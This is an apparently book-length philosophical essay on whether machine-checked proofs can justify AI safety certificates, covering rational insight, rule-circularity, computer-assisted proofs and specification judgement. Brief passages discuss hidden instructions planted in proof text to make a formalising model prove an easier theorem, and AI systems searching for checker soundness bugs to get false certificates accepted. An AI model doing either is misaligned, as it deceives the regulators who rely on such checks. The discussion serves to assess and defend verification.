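René Descartes gave the classic description of what the rationalist thinks is missing. His unfinished *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, abandoned by about 1628, recognises two routes to certain knowledge, intuition and deduction. He uses "intuition" for what a clear and attentive mind grasps so distinctly that no doubt remains. Deduction is a chain in which each link follows necessarily from earlier ones. Rule Three shows how much deduction depends on intuition. To know that 2 + 2 = 3 + 1, a person must see that 2 + 2 makes 4, that 3 + 1 makes 4, and that the conclusion follows from these two facts. This is almost exactly the inference that the Tortoise refused to draw. Achilles responded to that refusal by adding more premises, whereas Descartes requires the person to see that the conclusion follows.

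Descartes worried about long chains of reasoning because by the end a person only remembers having seen the early links. He advised reviewing the chain until memory hardly plays a part. Nobody can do that with a proof of several million steps, but a person can see once that every step of a certain form is valid, then let a checker confirm that each step has an approved form. A proof with ten million steps and twelve rules then requires about twelve acts of insight instead of ten million. The person must also see that a rule which holds in every case holds in this one, a small inference that Quine noticed is implicit in the word "whenever".

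The most thorough modern defence of this position is Laurence BonJour's *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1997). BonJour holds that a justified belief requires a reason that makes it more likely to be true, so a habit of inferring is not enough. His central argument is that recognising only experience as a source of justification leads to scepticism. Experience tells us directly about particular things at particular times and places. Any other belief, such as one about tomorrow's weather or a general law, depends on an inference, and the principle behind that inference goes beyond anything we have observed. If only experience can justify the principle, we have no reason to believe anything beyond what we experience directly.

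The same reasoning applies to proofs. Every argument has at least one step from premises to a conclusion. If each such step needs another argument to support it, the result is an endless regress, as with Achilles and his notebook. So, on BonJour's view, a person must simply see that some step follows.

BonJour does not claim that such seeing is infallible. People can have an apparent insight into something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* gives the example that a heap of beans seems obviously to remain a heap after we remove one bean, but someone who applies this ten thousand times will conclude that zero beans make a heap. BonJour also admits, in a passage that Morlock (2006) quotes, that no general a priori argument for rationalism could persuade a sceptic without begging the question.

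Casullo (2000) argues in *The Coherence of Empiricism* that rationalists have no advantage here. BonJour's argument depends on the claim that experience presents only particular objects, whereas principles of inference are general. So insight helps only if it gives us access to something general, such as the property of being triangular rather than a particular triangle. Rationalists say that the mind "grasps" or "apprehends" the property. These metaphors are borrowed from perception, which works by causal contact, and nobody can have causal contact with a property. BonJour tried to replace the metaphors with a theory of how a thought can be about triangularity, but Casullo argues that the theory at best explains how a thought can be about triangular things.

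Casullo also asks why we should think that beliefs based on apparent insight tend to be true. An a priori answer would rely on insight, and an answer from experience would make the whole justification empirical. BonJour replies that an insight is an excellent reason in its own right, and that anyone who demands a further reason is refusing to take insight seriously. Casullo responds that empiricists can say the same about their own standard, which is how well a belief fits with everything else we believe.

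I find it hard to escape the conclusion that BonJour is right about the regress and vague about what ends it.

 Carroll's notebook shows that justification has to stop somewhere, but it could stop at something other than seeing.

### Using a rule to prove itself sound

One candidate is a further proof. A logic teacher would defend modus ponens with a truth table. P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false, so just one of the four combinations makes both P and P → Q true, and Q is true there as well. The backwards rule, which infers P from Q and P → Q, fails this test because both its premises are true in a case where P is false. This is a good reason to prefer modus ponens, but anyone who follows it has to use modus ponens again, reasoning that if P and P → Q are both true, we are in the case where Q is also true, that they are both true, and that we are therefore in that case.

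Philosophers call such an argument rule-circular. Its conclusion is not among its premises, but it uses the rule that it defends. The logician Arthur Prior supplied, in 1960, the example that shows how little this can prove. He invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules:

- From A, infer A tonk B.
- From A tonk B, infer B.

A checker with these two rules will certify any statement. From 0 = 0, the first rule gives "0 = 0 tonk the reactor is safe", and from that the second gives "the reactor is safe". Every step matches a rule exactly, and a proof of the same form would prove that the reactor is unsafe.

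Now suppose someone asks whether the tonk rules preserve truth, and lets the defender use tonk in the answer. The defence of the second rule runs exactly parallel to the defence of modus ponens:

| Step | Modus ponens | The second tonk rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the connective means | "A → B" is true just when: if A is true, then B is true | "A tonk B" is true just when: A is true tonk B is true |
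| Assume true premises | A is true, and "A → B" is true | "A tonk B" is true |
| Apply the meaning | If A is true, then B is true | A is true tonk B is true |
| Apply the rule under test | B is true | B is true |

The first tonk rule can be proved sound in the same way. Its defender assumes that A is true, uses the rule to infer that (A is true) tonk (B is true), and concludes that "A tonk B" is true. Even the backwards rule can be proved sound if its defender may argue backwards. So when a checker proves its own rules sound using those same rules, the proof gives us no reason to trust the checker.

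The fault in tonk is visible from outside its rules. The first rule requires A tonk B to be true whenever A is true, and the second requires it to be false whenever B is false, so when A is true and B is false, no truth table can satisfy both. In 1962 the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a more general test: a new connective must not let us prove any statement that doesn't contain it unless we could already prove that statement. Tests like these help designers use a few simple rules to examine more complicated ones. They can leave fewer rules without independent support, but running them still requires some rules, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits how far any consistent system can go in establishing its own consistency.

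### Accounts that do without insight

Several philosophers have tried to explain what entitles us to modus ponens, and not to tonk, without any appeal to seeing.

In a 2003 exchange with Williamson, Paul Boghossian proposed that people reason blindly at this level but are blameless for it. He argues that a person must be willing to reason by modus ponens to have the concept "if". Nobody could check that the rule is valid before using it, because checking would require the concept, so nobody is at fault for using it unexamined. This defense does not cover tonk, because tonk's rules fail to define a concept.

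Williamson replied that a person can reject the inference and still have the concept, because she understands the word. There is at least one eminent example. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee published what he took to be counterexamples to modus ponens. Before the 1980 American election, it was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it was not Reagan it would be Anderson, the other Republican in the race. It was not reasonable to believe that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, because Carter was running well ahead of Anderson. McGee may be wrong about this, but he plainly understands "if". (His example concerns the English word. The checker's arrow has a truth table, and modus ponens holds for it in McGee's case too.)

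Schechter and Enoch, in *Meaning and Justification*, argue more broadly that facts about meaning cannot fundamentally explain our right to use modus ponens. Boghossian (2012) concedes in *What is inference?* that a correct account of inference threatens his earlier view. Blamelessness is also not quite what a regulator wants, because someone raised from childhood to argue backwards might be blameless too and would approve unsafe systems.

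Crispin Wright argued in 2004 that we have an entitlement to some assumptions, meaning a right to rely on them without first having evidence for them. Every inquiry takes some things for granted. A person who reads a thermometer assumes that it works, and if she checks it against another thermometer, she assumes that the other one works. Wright holds that we may trust such an assumption if we have no sufficient reason to think it false and if any attempt to justify it would rely on assumptions that are no more secure. Modus ponens seems to meet both conditions. We lose the entitlement when reasons for doubt appear, as they do for tonk after a three-line derivation and for the backwards rule when somebody finds the burst pipe.

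The main objection is that both conditions describe our situation rather than the rule. Trusting a rule may well be sensible if we have to trust something and cannot do better, but this does not make the rule any likelier to preserve truth. Gottlob Frege was arguably entitled to his axiom about collections until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction that followed from it, but his logic had been unsound from the start.

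Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know that the process is reliable. Modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood, so on this view a person who uses it is justified without any insight into the rule. Boghossian rejects this view because of a case that BonJour invented. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, but he seems unjustified in believing it. Similarly, a student who infers Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic makes an inference that cannot lead from truths to a falsehood, but she has no justification for it.

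Reliabilism has another drawback for anyone who wants a certificate. It counts the regulator's belief as justified if the checker's rules are in fact reliable, but she wanted to know whether they are. She could cite the rules' long record of success, but she would be inferring from past cases to the next one, which is the kind of inference BonJour's argument started from.

Neither these accounts nor BonJour's clearly succeeds. This matters less in practice than it may seem to, because every alternative to proof depends on the same rules. An engineer who relies on tests, for example, reasons that a test would have revealed faulty brakes, that it revealed no fault, and that the brakes are therefore not faulty. Someone who thinks modus ponens rests on rational insight can consistently regard a checked proof as far better evidence than a hunch, because the insight concerns a few elementary rules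 that all parties already use, not the AI system.

### Axioms and finite systems

Mathematicians do disagree about some axioms. In *Intuition and Observation*, Ash and Clarke-Doane review the attempts to justify the axioms of set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The traditional answer is that they are self-evident, and Gödel wrote that they "force themselves upon us as being true". But some standard axioms are not self-evident. The axiom of Foundation, for example, rules out sets that contain themselves, which some mathematicians and computer scientists find useful. Making Foundation part of the meaning of "set" doesn't help. Ash and Clarke-Doane point out that we could then ask whether there are "shmets", objects just like sets except that Foundation need not hold for them, and no definition will answer that.

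Russell came to think instead that we accept an axiom because we can see that its consequences are true, much as physicists accept a law because it fits their observations. The axiom of choice, for example, implies that for any two sets, either they have the same size or one is larger, which sounds right. But it also implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one could divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Mathematicians have to weigh the attractive consequences against the strange ones. Ash and Clarke-Doane object that the comparison with physics fails here, because scientists largely agree about what they observe, while mathematicians conspicuously disagree about what is intuitive.

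Much safety work can avoid this dispute. Take a digital version of the toy car, which records the gap in whole metres from 0 to 1,000 and its speed in whole metres per second from 0 to 50. It has 1,001 × 51 = 51,051 possible states. A certificate could be a list of the states that the car may enter. The checker confirms that the starting state is on the list, that no state on the list breaks the specification, and that every state on the list leads only to states on the list. This calculation is finite and uses neither Choice nor Foundation. We also need a very elementary form of induction on the number of steps to conclude that no drive of any length ends in a violation.

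Models with continuous speeds and distances are harder to treat in this way, and people who work in Lean often use a form of Choice without thinking about it. Even then, as Kang and Kim showed, a theorem of the form "no run ever leads to a violation" can be false only if the axioms contradict one another. Choice adds no risk of its own, because Gödel's work in the late 1930s implies that if set theory with Choice proves such a theorem, set theory without Choice proves it too.

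### Hilbert's strokes and Tait's reply

Hilbert thought that even the finite calculation rests on intuition, though a more modest kind than Descartes had in mind. In the 1920s he took numbers to be rows of strokes, so that 2 is || and 3 is |||. The equation 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 then means that two rows, put together in either order, give the same figure, and "3 is greater than 2" means that one row extends beyond the other. People recognise these facts by looking. Hilbert thought logic could not supply this ability, because anyone who uses logic must already be able to tell signs apart. He called reasoning that stays within these limits finitary.

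Formal proofs are also rows of signs, so checking one is a finitary task. Hilbert hoped to show, using only finitary reasoning, that the rest of mathematics, with all its infinite sets, would never produce a contradiction. Regardless of whether he succeeded, his account describes rather well what a person does when she checks the three-line proof of Q by hand. If "relying on intuition" means only recognising letters, then every certificate relies on it, and this is not a problem.

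The American philosopher William Tait argued in his 1981 paper *Finitism* that intuition of signs cannot support the general claims that Hilbert based on it. Even a finitary mathematician wants to say that a + b = b + a for every pair of numbers. Looking at strokes can at most settle particular cases, and only small ones, because nobody can take in a row of a billion strokes. Casullo raised a similar difficulty for rational insight, since BonJour, like Hilbert, needs something particular to support a general claim.

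Tait's alternative starts from the idea of a finite sequence, something that we build by repeating one operation. This idea allows us to define functions by saying what happens at zero and how to get from each number to the next. Addition, for instance, has the two equations

$$a + 0 = a, \qquad a + (n+1) = (a+n) + 1.$$

We compute $a + 3$ by applying the second equation three times and then the first. Mathematicians call such functions primitive recursive. The number of repetitions is fixed before a repetition begins, so the calculation always ends. Tait's thesis is that finitary reasoning is exactly what we can carry out with these functions and induction over equations between them. This system, called primitive recursive arithmetic, is strong enough for the induction in the digital car's certificate.

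Tait thought that all non-trivial reasoning about numbers presupposes this arithmetic, so a sceptic has no firmer ground from which to criticise it. He did not claim that people see its truth in some special way. His view is therefore much closer to Wright's entitlement than to Descartes' intuition, and it faces the same objection as Wright's, that a practice isn't correct just because no one can assess it from outside. Still, it is hard to think of a more modest assumption for a certificate to rest on, since anyone who doubted this arithmetic would also have to doubt that the checker's source code has a definite number of lines.

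Both accounts concern calculations that somebody carries out. Hilbert required that a person be able to survey the signs completely, and a proof with ten million steps is far too long for that. When the regulator relies on such a proof, a physical machine performs the calculation and she reads only its one-word result on a screen.

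## The view that a computer's verdict is experimental evidence

Mathematicians first had to decide how to treat a proof that depends on a computer in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced that they had proved the four-colour theorem in a two-page note, *Every planar map is four colorable* (1976). The theorem, first proposed in 1852, says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border always differ. The full proof appeared in 1977 and depends on a computer calculation that no person has worked through.

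The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded in 1979 that mathematicians know the four-color theorem in much the way that physicists know the result of an experiment. If he was right, a regulator's belief in any safety certificate too long to read would also rest partly on an observation of a machine's output.

### What the computer calculated

Appel and Haken start by supposing that the theorem is false. Some maps would then need five colours, and one of those maps would have the fewest countries. They show that this smallest map cannot exist, using two ideas that go back to Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a mistaken proof in 1879.

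Appel and Haken call a set of configurations (small arrangements of neighbouring countries) unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. Wilson explains in his history of the problem that Kempe found such a set using Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of countries, borders and meeting points. If exactly three borders meet at every meeting point, the formula implies that the countries of an $n$-country map have $6 - 12/n$ neighbours on average. This is less than six, so some country must have five neighbours or fewer.

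The other idea is reducibility. A configuration is reducible if the smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain it. A country with three neighbours is an easy example. If we remove it, the remaining map is smaller, so four colours are enough. The three neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves one for the missing country, so the original map did not need five colours. Kempe had a cleverer argument for a country with four neighbours, based on recolouring chains of countries. He mistakenly thought it also worked for five neighbours, and mathematicians believed him for eleven years.

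An unavoidable set consisting only of reducible configurations would prove the theorem, because the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of them, which is impossible if they are all reducible. Nobody could show that a country with five neighbours is reducible, so Appel and Haken replaced it with well over a thousand larger configurations. To test one of these, a computer goes through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it. In the simplest case, it confirms that every colouring of the ring extends to the countries inside, after Kempe's method of recolouring if necessary. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings, even when those that differ only by swapping colours are counted as one. Lipton (2009) remarks in *the four color theorem* that checking even one configuration seems impossible for a person.

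Accounts of the proof often give the number of configurations as 1,834 or 1,482, because Appel and Haken shortened their list by removing redundant ones. A configuration is redundant if it contains a smaller one on the list, since any map with the larger one also has the smaller. The exact number has no special significance. Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, proved the theorem again with a different set of 2,822, all reducible in the simplest way.

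Paulson's *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023) reports that the proof also required people to examine about ten thousand neighbourhoods of countries by hand. Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work. Paulson, who has spent his career building proof assistants, notes that people worried about errors in the code but nobody seemed bothered about errors in her part.

### Tymoczko's argument

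Tymoczko held that a proof convinces mathematicians, that one could in principle write it in a formal system, and that a person can survey it, which means looking it over and verifying it without relying on anything else. The four-colour proof had no trouble with the first two conditions, but it failed the third. In a passage that Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, quote, he wrote that "no mathematician has seen a proof of the 4CT". What mathematicians had, on his account, was an argument like this:

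1. If every configuration on the list is reducible, the theorem is true.
2. A carefully written program reported that every configuration on the list is reducible.
3. Carefully written programs reliably output true claims.
4. So the theorem is true.

Line 1 is ordinary mathematics. Line 2 reports an event in Illinois, and line 3 is a generalisation about equipment, like the claim that a certain telescope does not distort images. Reasoning alone cannot establish line 2 or line 3. Tymoczko accepted that mathematicians knew the theorem, but he concluded that their knowledge was a posteriori (dependent on observation), while mathematical knowledge was supposed to be a priori (justified by reasoning alone).

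Line 3 certainly has exceptions. Tanswell and Berg mention the early Pentium processors, which got some divisions wrong. The mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered the fault when errors appeared in his work on prime numbers. Tanswell and Berg also report that Google's calculator, when they were writing, gave 0 for 999,999,999,999,999 minus 999,999,999,999,998.

"Experiment" is a slightly misleading word for what the computer did, though. Extensive calculations support the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers, but Paulson points out that nobody accepts them as a proof. Those calculations cover only a sample of infinitely many cases, whereas the four-colour program covered every case on its list, so nobody had to generalise from some configurations to the rest. If running the program was an experiment, this is only because a physical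 machine did the work.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that traditional proofs also rely on empirical evidence. A reader who accepts a long calculation on paper relies on the empirical fact that somebody carried it out correctly, and people are worse at routine calculation than computers. One could conclude either that the four-colour proof is nothing new or that mathematics was always partly empirical, and Detlefsen and Luker leaned towards the second view.

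### Mathematics with mistakes in it

De Toffoli (2021), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, argues that the traditional proofs that people actually produce have always left room for error. Much of the resistance to computers assumes otherwise. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but it had a gap that took him about a year to repair, with help from his former student Richard Taylor. Max Dehn published an argument for an important lemma in 1910, and other mathematicians built on it for 19 years before Hellmuth Kneser found a gap in it. A correct proof did not appear until 1957.

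It seems harsh to put Dehn in the same category as someone who publishes nonsense. De Toffoli therefore ties justification to what she calls a simil-proof. A simil-proof is an argument that looks like a proof to people with the relevant training who have checked its parts, and that they can share with others who might find a mistake. A mathematician with a simil-proof is justified, even if the argument turns out to be wrong.

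On this account, the mere possibility of a computer error does not rule out justification. De Toffoli even allows computer calculations in the checking of a simil-proof if they are explicitly defined and documented. But she leaves open whether anyone can verify a computer-assisted proof a priori, and she requires that trained people be able to grasp the argument, if only by dividing it among themselves. A community could perhaps do this for the thousands of pages that classify the finite simple groups, but not for a formal proof with billions of steps, which is too long for any group of people to get through.

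### Burge on memory

In 1998 the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that mathematicians do not need line 3 of Tymoczko's argument. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) defends his view with the example of a mathematician who stops in the middle of a proof, wonders whether she has already proved a lemma, remembers that she has, and carries on. It is an empirical fact that she proved the lemma that morning at her whiteboard, but her reason for believing the lemma is the proof she remembers. She doesn't infer the lemma from the premise that her memory is reliable. If she did, mathematical papers would have to be full of claims about their authors' memories.

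Burge calls memory a rational resource, and he says the same of eyesight when someone uses it to read a proof. People may trust such a resource without testing it first, unless they find a reason to doubt it. Relying on a thermometer is different because it involves more than reasoning.

Burge compares relying on the computer in the proof of the four-colour theorem to relying on memory. Appel and Haken had designed the program to do what they would have done by hand, so at any moment they could in principle have said which configuration it was working on and how far it had got. Since the machine was carrying out their own reasoning, they could accept its output without first establishing that it was reliable. Wright's entitlement has much the same structure. Burge contrasts this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has usually been right, we have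 good inductive grounds to believe the next claim, but those grounds are evidence about the person and don't let us share in the reasoning.

The comparison with memory is weakest on testing. We cannot test our memory without relying on it, so we have little choice but to trust it by default. We can test a program independently. New programs usually contain mistakes, so it would be careless to believe the output of an untested one. Duede and Davey agree that Appel and Haken had to test the computer and the program. They say that the tests only showed that the device could carry out the reasoning, and that the reasoning, not the tests, supports the theorem. Tymoczko could answer that if Appel and Haken had no right to believe the output without the tests, the tests were part of their justification. It is hard to think of a fact that would settle this, since both sides want the tests and agree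 that a failed one would undermine the result.

### Replacing the special-purpose program

Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord, who both work on automated reasoning, replied to Tymoczko in 2007 by distinguishing between finding a proof and checking it. Tymoczko had written about Appel and Haken's special-purpose program, which readers had to trust in full. By 2005 Georges Gonthier had produced a new proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq, so readers now had to trust only Coq's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Any other software that helped to find the proof has no bearing on whether belief in the result is justified. Arkoudas and Bringsjord suggest that engineers could build a device that only checks proofs. It would be much easier to verify than computer hardware in general because its specification would be so simple.

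They also respond to the worry that nobody can know a statement too long to take in. Hardly anyone can grasp at a glance that a million-digit number equals itself, for example, but a person can refer to such a statement indirectly, as "the statement that this proof establishes", and know that it is true.

All this greatly reduces what we have to trust. We can now replace line 3 of Tymoczko's argument, which was about carefully written programs in general, with a claim about one short program that thousands of people have used. But that claim is still about whether a machine does what its designers intended, so anyone who thought the original line 3 made the theorem empirical will think the new one does too. Arkoudas and Bringsjord therefore still need something like Burge's argument to show that our knowledge of the theorem is a priori.

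McEvoy (2008), in *The epistemological status of computer-assisted proofs*, considers and rejects four reasons for calling these proofs a posteriori: nobody can survey some of them, they depend on empirical claims about the reliability of computers, the computer or program might contain errors, and using a computer introduces an experimental element. The first and third reasons would clearly apply to proofs made without computers too, since no individual can survey the classification of the finite simple groups and people also make errors. The experimental element seems to be just the use of a machine. McEvoy's rejection of the second reason, the reliability of computers, is harder to accept.

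Johansen and Misfeldt (2016), in *Computers as a Source of A Posteriori Knowledge in Mathematics*, agree that the older literature had faults that needed McEvoy's correction, but they argue that his defence fails. They also complain that the whole debate rests on several unfortunate conceptual reductions. It is easy, at least, to confuse two questions when asking whether the four-colour proof is a priori. One is about the argument, which contains only mathematics, and the other is about why a particular person believes its conclusion. A student who believes Fermat's Last Theorem because her lecturer told her so has an empirical reason, even though Wiles's proof contains no observations.

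### Neural networks and transparent checkers

Duede and Davey apply Burge's view to modern AI. They imagine a mathematician who trains a neural network to distinguish graphs that need at most four colours from graphs that need more. (A graph here is a set of points, one for each country, with lines joining neighbouring countries.) The network makes no mistakes on a large set of test cases. The mathematician then runs it on the 1,834 graphs from the four-colour proof, and it classifies all of them as four-colourable.

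This simplifies the real calculation, which was about extending the colourings of a ring, but the example does not depend on the details. The mathematician now has strong evidence, but unlike Appel and Haken, she cannot say how the machine evaluates a graph. She can inspect millions of numerical weights without finding any procedure she would recognise as her own reasoning. Her evidence is the network's record on past cases, so Duede and Davey conclude that it gives her only inductive support. The same would hold for a network trained to label AI systems as safe or unsafe.

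Their other claim is more surprising. Suppose an opaque network also stores a formal proof of its result, too long for any person to read, and the mathematician runs a proof checker on the file. She understands the checker completely. At any moment she could in principle say what it was doing, such as testing whether a certain line followed by modus ponens. By Burge's reasoning, she then knows a priori that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the statement is true, even though nobody understands how the network found the proof.

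If this is right, it gives philosophical support to the hope that we need to trust only a small checker. But the mathematician must really understand that checker. If her colleagues optimised it until nobody could follow it, she would be in the same position as she was with the network. The step from "a correct proof exists" to "the statement is true" also assumes that the rules preserve truth, and BonJour thought only insight could support that assumption.

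### Deviant rules and tired readers

Tanswell and Berg deny that checking can turn an AI system's output into a mathematical justification. They suppose that a language model has passed whatever reliability test we like, so their argument does not depend on AI being bad at mathematics.

Such a model has learned from a finite number of examples, which fit many different patterns. Kripke's standard illustration is "quus", an operation that agrees with addition until the total passes some enormous number and then gives different answers. Tanswell and Berg add that a model might have learned something like addition in which 2 + 2 is 4, except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it is 5. No list of past successes can rule out every such pattern.

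People also learn from finite examples, but Tanswell and Berg think people's case differs from that of language models. People share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely diverge in what they learn and soon notice when they do. Language models already fail in odd places nobody predicted.

Tanswell and Berg compare the resulting evidence to the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, which uses randomly chosen numbers to look for signs that a number is not prime. Each round misses a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that 50 independent rounds all miss it is less than one in $10^{30}$. Mathematicians still don't count this as a proof, so a proof must offer something other than reliability.

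A regulator might reply that she would gladly accept a failure rate of one in $10^{30}$, but nobody has proved such a bound for a language model. The bound for Miller–Rabin is a theorem that covers every number, including one picked by an opponent, because the test makes its random choices after the number is picked. A language model's past record is evidence only about inputs similar to those in the record.

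Tanswell and Berg doubt that people can check a language model's proofs well. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which the machine does the creative work and a person watches for errors. Mathematicians often judge a colleague's paper by its main ideas and whether its methods suit the problem, and they expect errors in the difficult parts. But a language model can make a mistake anywhere, even in a routine phrase that no trained person would get wrong, and its prose remains fluent when it does. As models improve, errors become rarer, which makes it harder for readers to stay attentive.

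A proof checker does not get tired, but a proof in ordinary prose must be translated into a formal language before it can be checked. A language model usually does this translation, which is called autoformalisation. Tanswell and Berg argue that the result can be no more trustworthy than the translation. If the checker rejects the formal version, the prose proof may still be valid, because the model may have translated it badly. If the checker accepts it, the model may have produced something trivial or added an assumption. An author who wanted undeserved credit could even hide an instruction in the text telling the model to formalise an easier theorem. Somebody would have to read the formal version to rule this out, and would again be a reverse centaur.

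This is a good reason to distrust a pipeline in which a model writes everything, but a much weaker one when a person has written the formal statement and the model supplies only the proof. Suppose a model has learned quus instead of addition. The proof assistant's library defines addition, and the model cannot change that definition. The kernel will reject any step that holds for quus but not for addition, because the step will not match a rule. The formal proof also need not resemble an earlier version in prose, since any valid proof of the right statement will do. Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who makes this point about "theorems we have already stated". They also concede that the danger depends partly on whether the system checks the proof against a particular theorem.

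Their argument therefore applies mainly to the statement and its definitions, which the model writes but the kernel cannot test. These are usually much shorter than the proof. Still, if AI systems begin to write thousands of specifications, the people who read them will be in the position Doctorow describes.

### Whether a correct proof is a useful one

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) make a different complaint, that the debate pays too much attention to correctness. They call a proof formally correct if somebody could write it out in a formal system, and they argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to do what mathematicians want from proofs.

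Correctness isn't sufficient because a program could produce correct proofs that nobody cares about, or that settle a good question without explaining anything. The mathematician William Thurston thought that the fuss about the four-colour proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. In his view, mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and the computer had not helped them do that.

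As for necessity, Weatherall and Wolfson point to fruitful mistakes. Henri Poincaré's 1895 founding paper on algebraic topology was full of errors. One false claim led him to the Poincaré conjecture, which, along with related conjectures, occupied some of the best mathematicians of the following century. Frege's contradictory system had a similar effect on logic. Weatherall and Wolfson regard formal logic as a mathematical model of how mathematicians reason. If mathematicians came to accept an argument that no known system could express, Weatherall and Wolfson would expect logicians to look for a better system, much as physicists saw a problem with their model when Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions.

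A safety certificate serves a narrower purpose than a proof in a journal. The regulator wants to know that no run of the system breaks the specification. She does not need the proof to inspire new mathematics, and an erroneous proof that does so is of no use to her. Weatherall and Wolfson themselves say that incorrect proofs do not justify anything on their own.

Their point about understanding does carry over, as the toy car shows. Anyone who reads its invariant can see that safety depends on the brakes. The digital car's list of permitted states is an equally good proof, but it does not show which assumption will cause trouble on a wet road. A certificate that nobody understands may be sound and still leave people unaware of how close they are to conditions it does not cover.

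### What a regulator should do about it

Burge holds that the regulator may believe the checker's verdict as long as she understands the checker and has no reason to doubt it, while Tymoczko holds that she needs evidence that the checker is reliable before she believes anything it reports. On either view, she could lose her justification by learning that a memory chip had failed or that a programmer had typed the wrong variable. People discover such faults by observation and cannot deduce them from the axioms of logic.

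The difference nearly disappears in practice once reasons for doubt are public. People found soundness bugs in well-known proof checkers in 2026, so a regulator who follows Burge can no longer say she has no reason for doubt. She has to find out whether a bug affects her version and whether someone has fixed it, as Tymoczko would have told her to do from the start. Both would also advise her to run the proof again through an independent checker, which de Bruijn's design allows.

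On Burge's view, people may rely on a checker until a reason for doubt turns up. This is awkward for institutions, because an agency that never looks for bugs can keep relying on its checker indefinitely. It would be sensible to assign someone to look for bugs.

Neither view was designed for an author who is trying to fool the checker. The support for Tymoczko's premise about reliable programs comes from their past performance, mostly on proofs by people who were trying to get things right. A checker's success with a million honest proofs would be very little evidence that it could handle a file from an AI system looking for a soundness bug. The analogy with memory has the same problem. We trust our memories by default partly because nobody is usually trying to plant false ones, and a mathematician who learned that somebody was doing so would recheck her lemmas.

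Tanswell and Berg ask whether anyone can imagine doubting Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes because of an attack on the apparatus that produced it. A reader can check that proof in a few minutes without any apparatus. The regulator can't check a ten-million-step certificate this way, so her confidence should depend on how hard experts have tried to make the checker accept something false.

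## The view that human judgement remains in the specification and the world model

Suppose the experts have tried for years to fool the checker and have never succeeded. The regulator can then treat the proof as valid and the checker as correct, which settles the first two of the four questions about a certificate. She now knows that a formula follows from certain axioms. The formula has symbols for the car's speed and the gap in front of it, but no rule of logic connects those symbols to a car. Somebody still has to judge whether the specification captures what people want and whether the world model fits the road. People who hold this view think that no improvement in checkers will remove the need for that judgement.

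In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists and philosophers argued over whether proofs about ordinary programs still depend on human judgement. The recent dispute about Guaranteed Safe AI raises many of the same issues.

### Proofs as messages

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argue in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem when it survives scrutiny and use by other mathematicians. They describe a proof as a message. Someone who finds one explains it to a colleague at a blackboard, writes it up if the colleague is convinced, and sends it to referees. Readers then put it in their own words, generalise it and use it in other proofs. The paper describes two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake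 in the other's, though both badly wanted to. The Japanese group gave way only after a third group obtained the American result with another proof.

De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody treats the formal verification of a program like this. It is too long and dull to read, so people believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". They concluded that verification was bound to fail. They also anticipated Pollack's point about specifications by noting that the step from people's requirements to a formal program must itself be informal. The paper opens with a remark by the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asks how anyone could show that a precise definition of correctness matches his vague feeling for it, and adds that "intuition is the final authority".

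The usual reply is that nobody needs to read the verification, because a checker does. *Fetzer* (2019), a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, agrees that formal proofs of programs are impenetrable but sees little cause for worry. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist known for specifying and verifying systems, answered the paper by De Millo et al. within months. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he credits the paper with excellent observations but complains that it offered a choice between engineering with no verification at all and a version that only naive enthusiasts believed in, though he admits there were quite a few of them. *Feedback on De Millo et al Paper*, notes for a course at the University of Edinburgh, points out that the paper's evidence was informal, drawn from the writers' own experience and one short example.

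The paper's predictions held up badly. Recto (2020), in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, cites the operating-system kernel seL4 and CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, as evidence that the paper was too pessimistic. The two surviving authors have not changed their minds. According to *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021), they and the moderator of their debate all agreed that the paper had stood the test of time.

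Both sides can be partly right. People still have to read the theorem and definitions, but these are usually short enough to explain at a blackboard, so the social process that De Millo and colleagues described can work on them.

### Models that leave out the moon

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued in "The Limits of Correctness" (1985) that the word "correct" implies more than a proof can establish. His example was an American early-warning radar in Greenland that reported a massive Soviet missile attack in October 1960 when it detected the rising moon.

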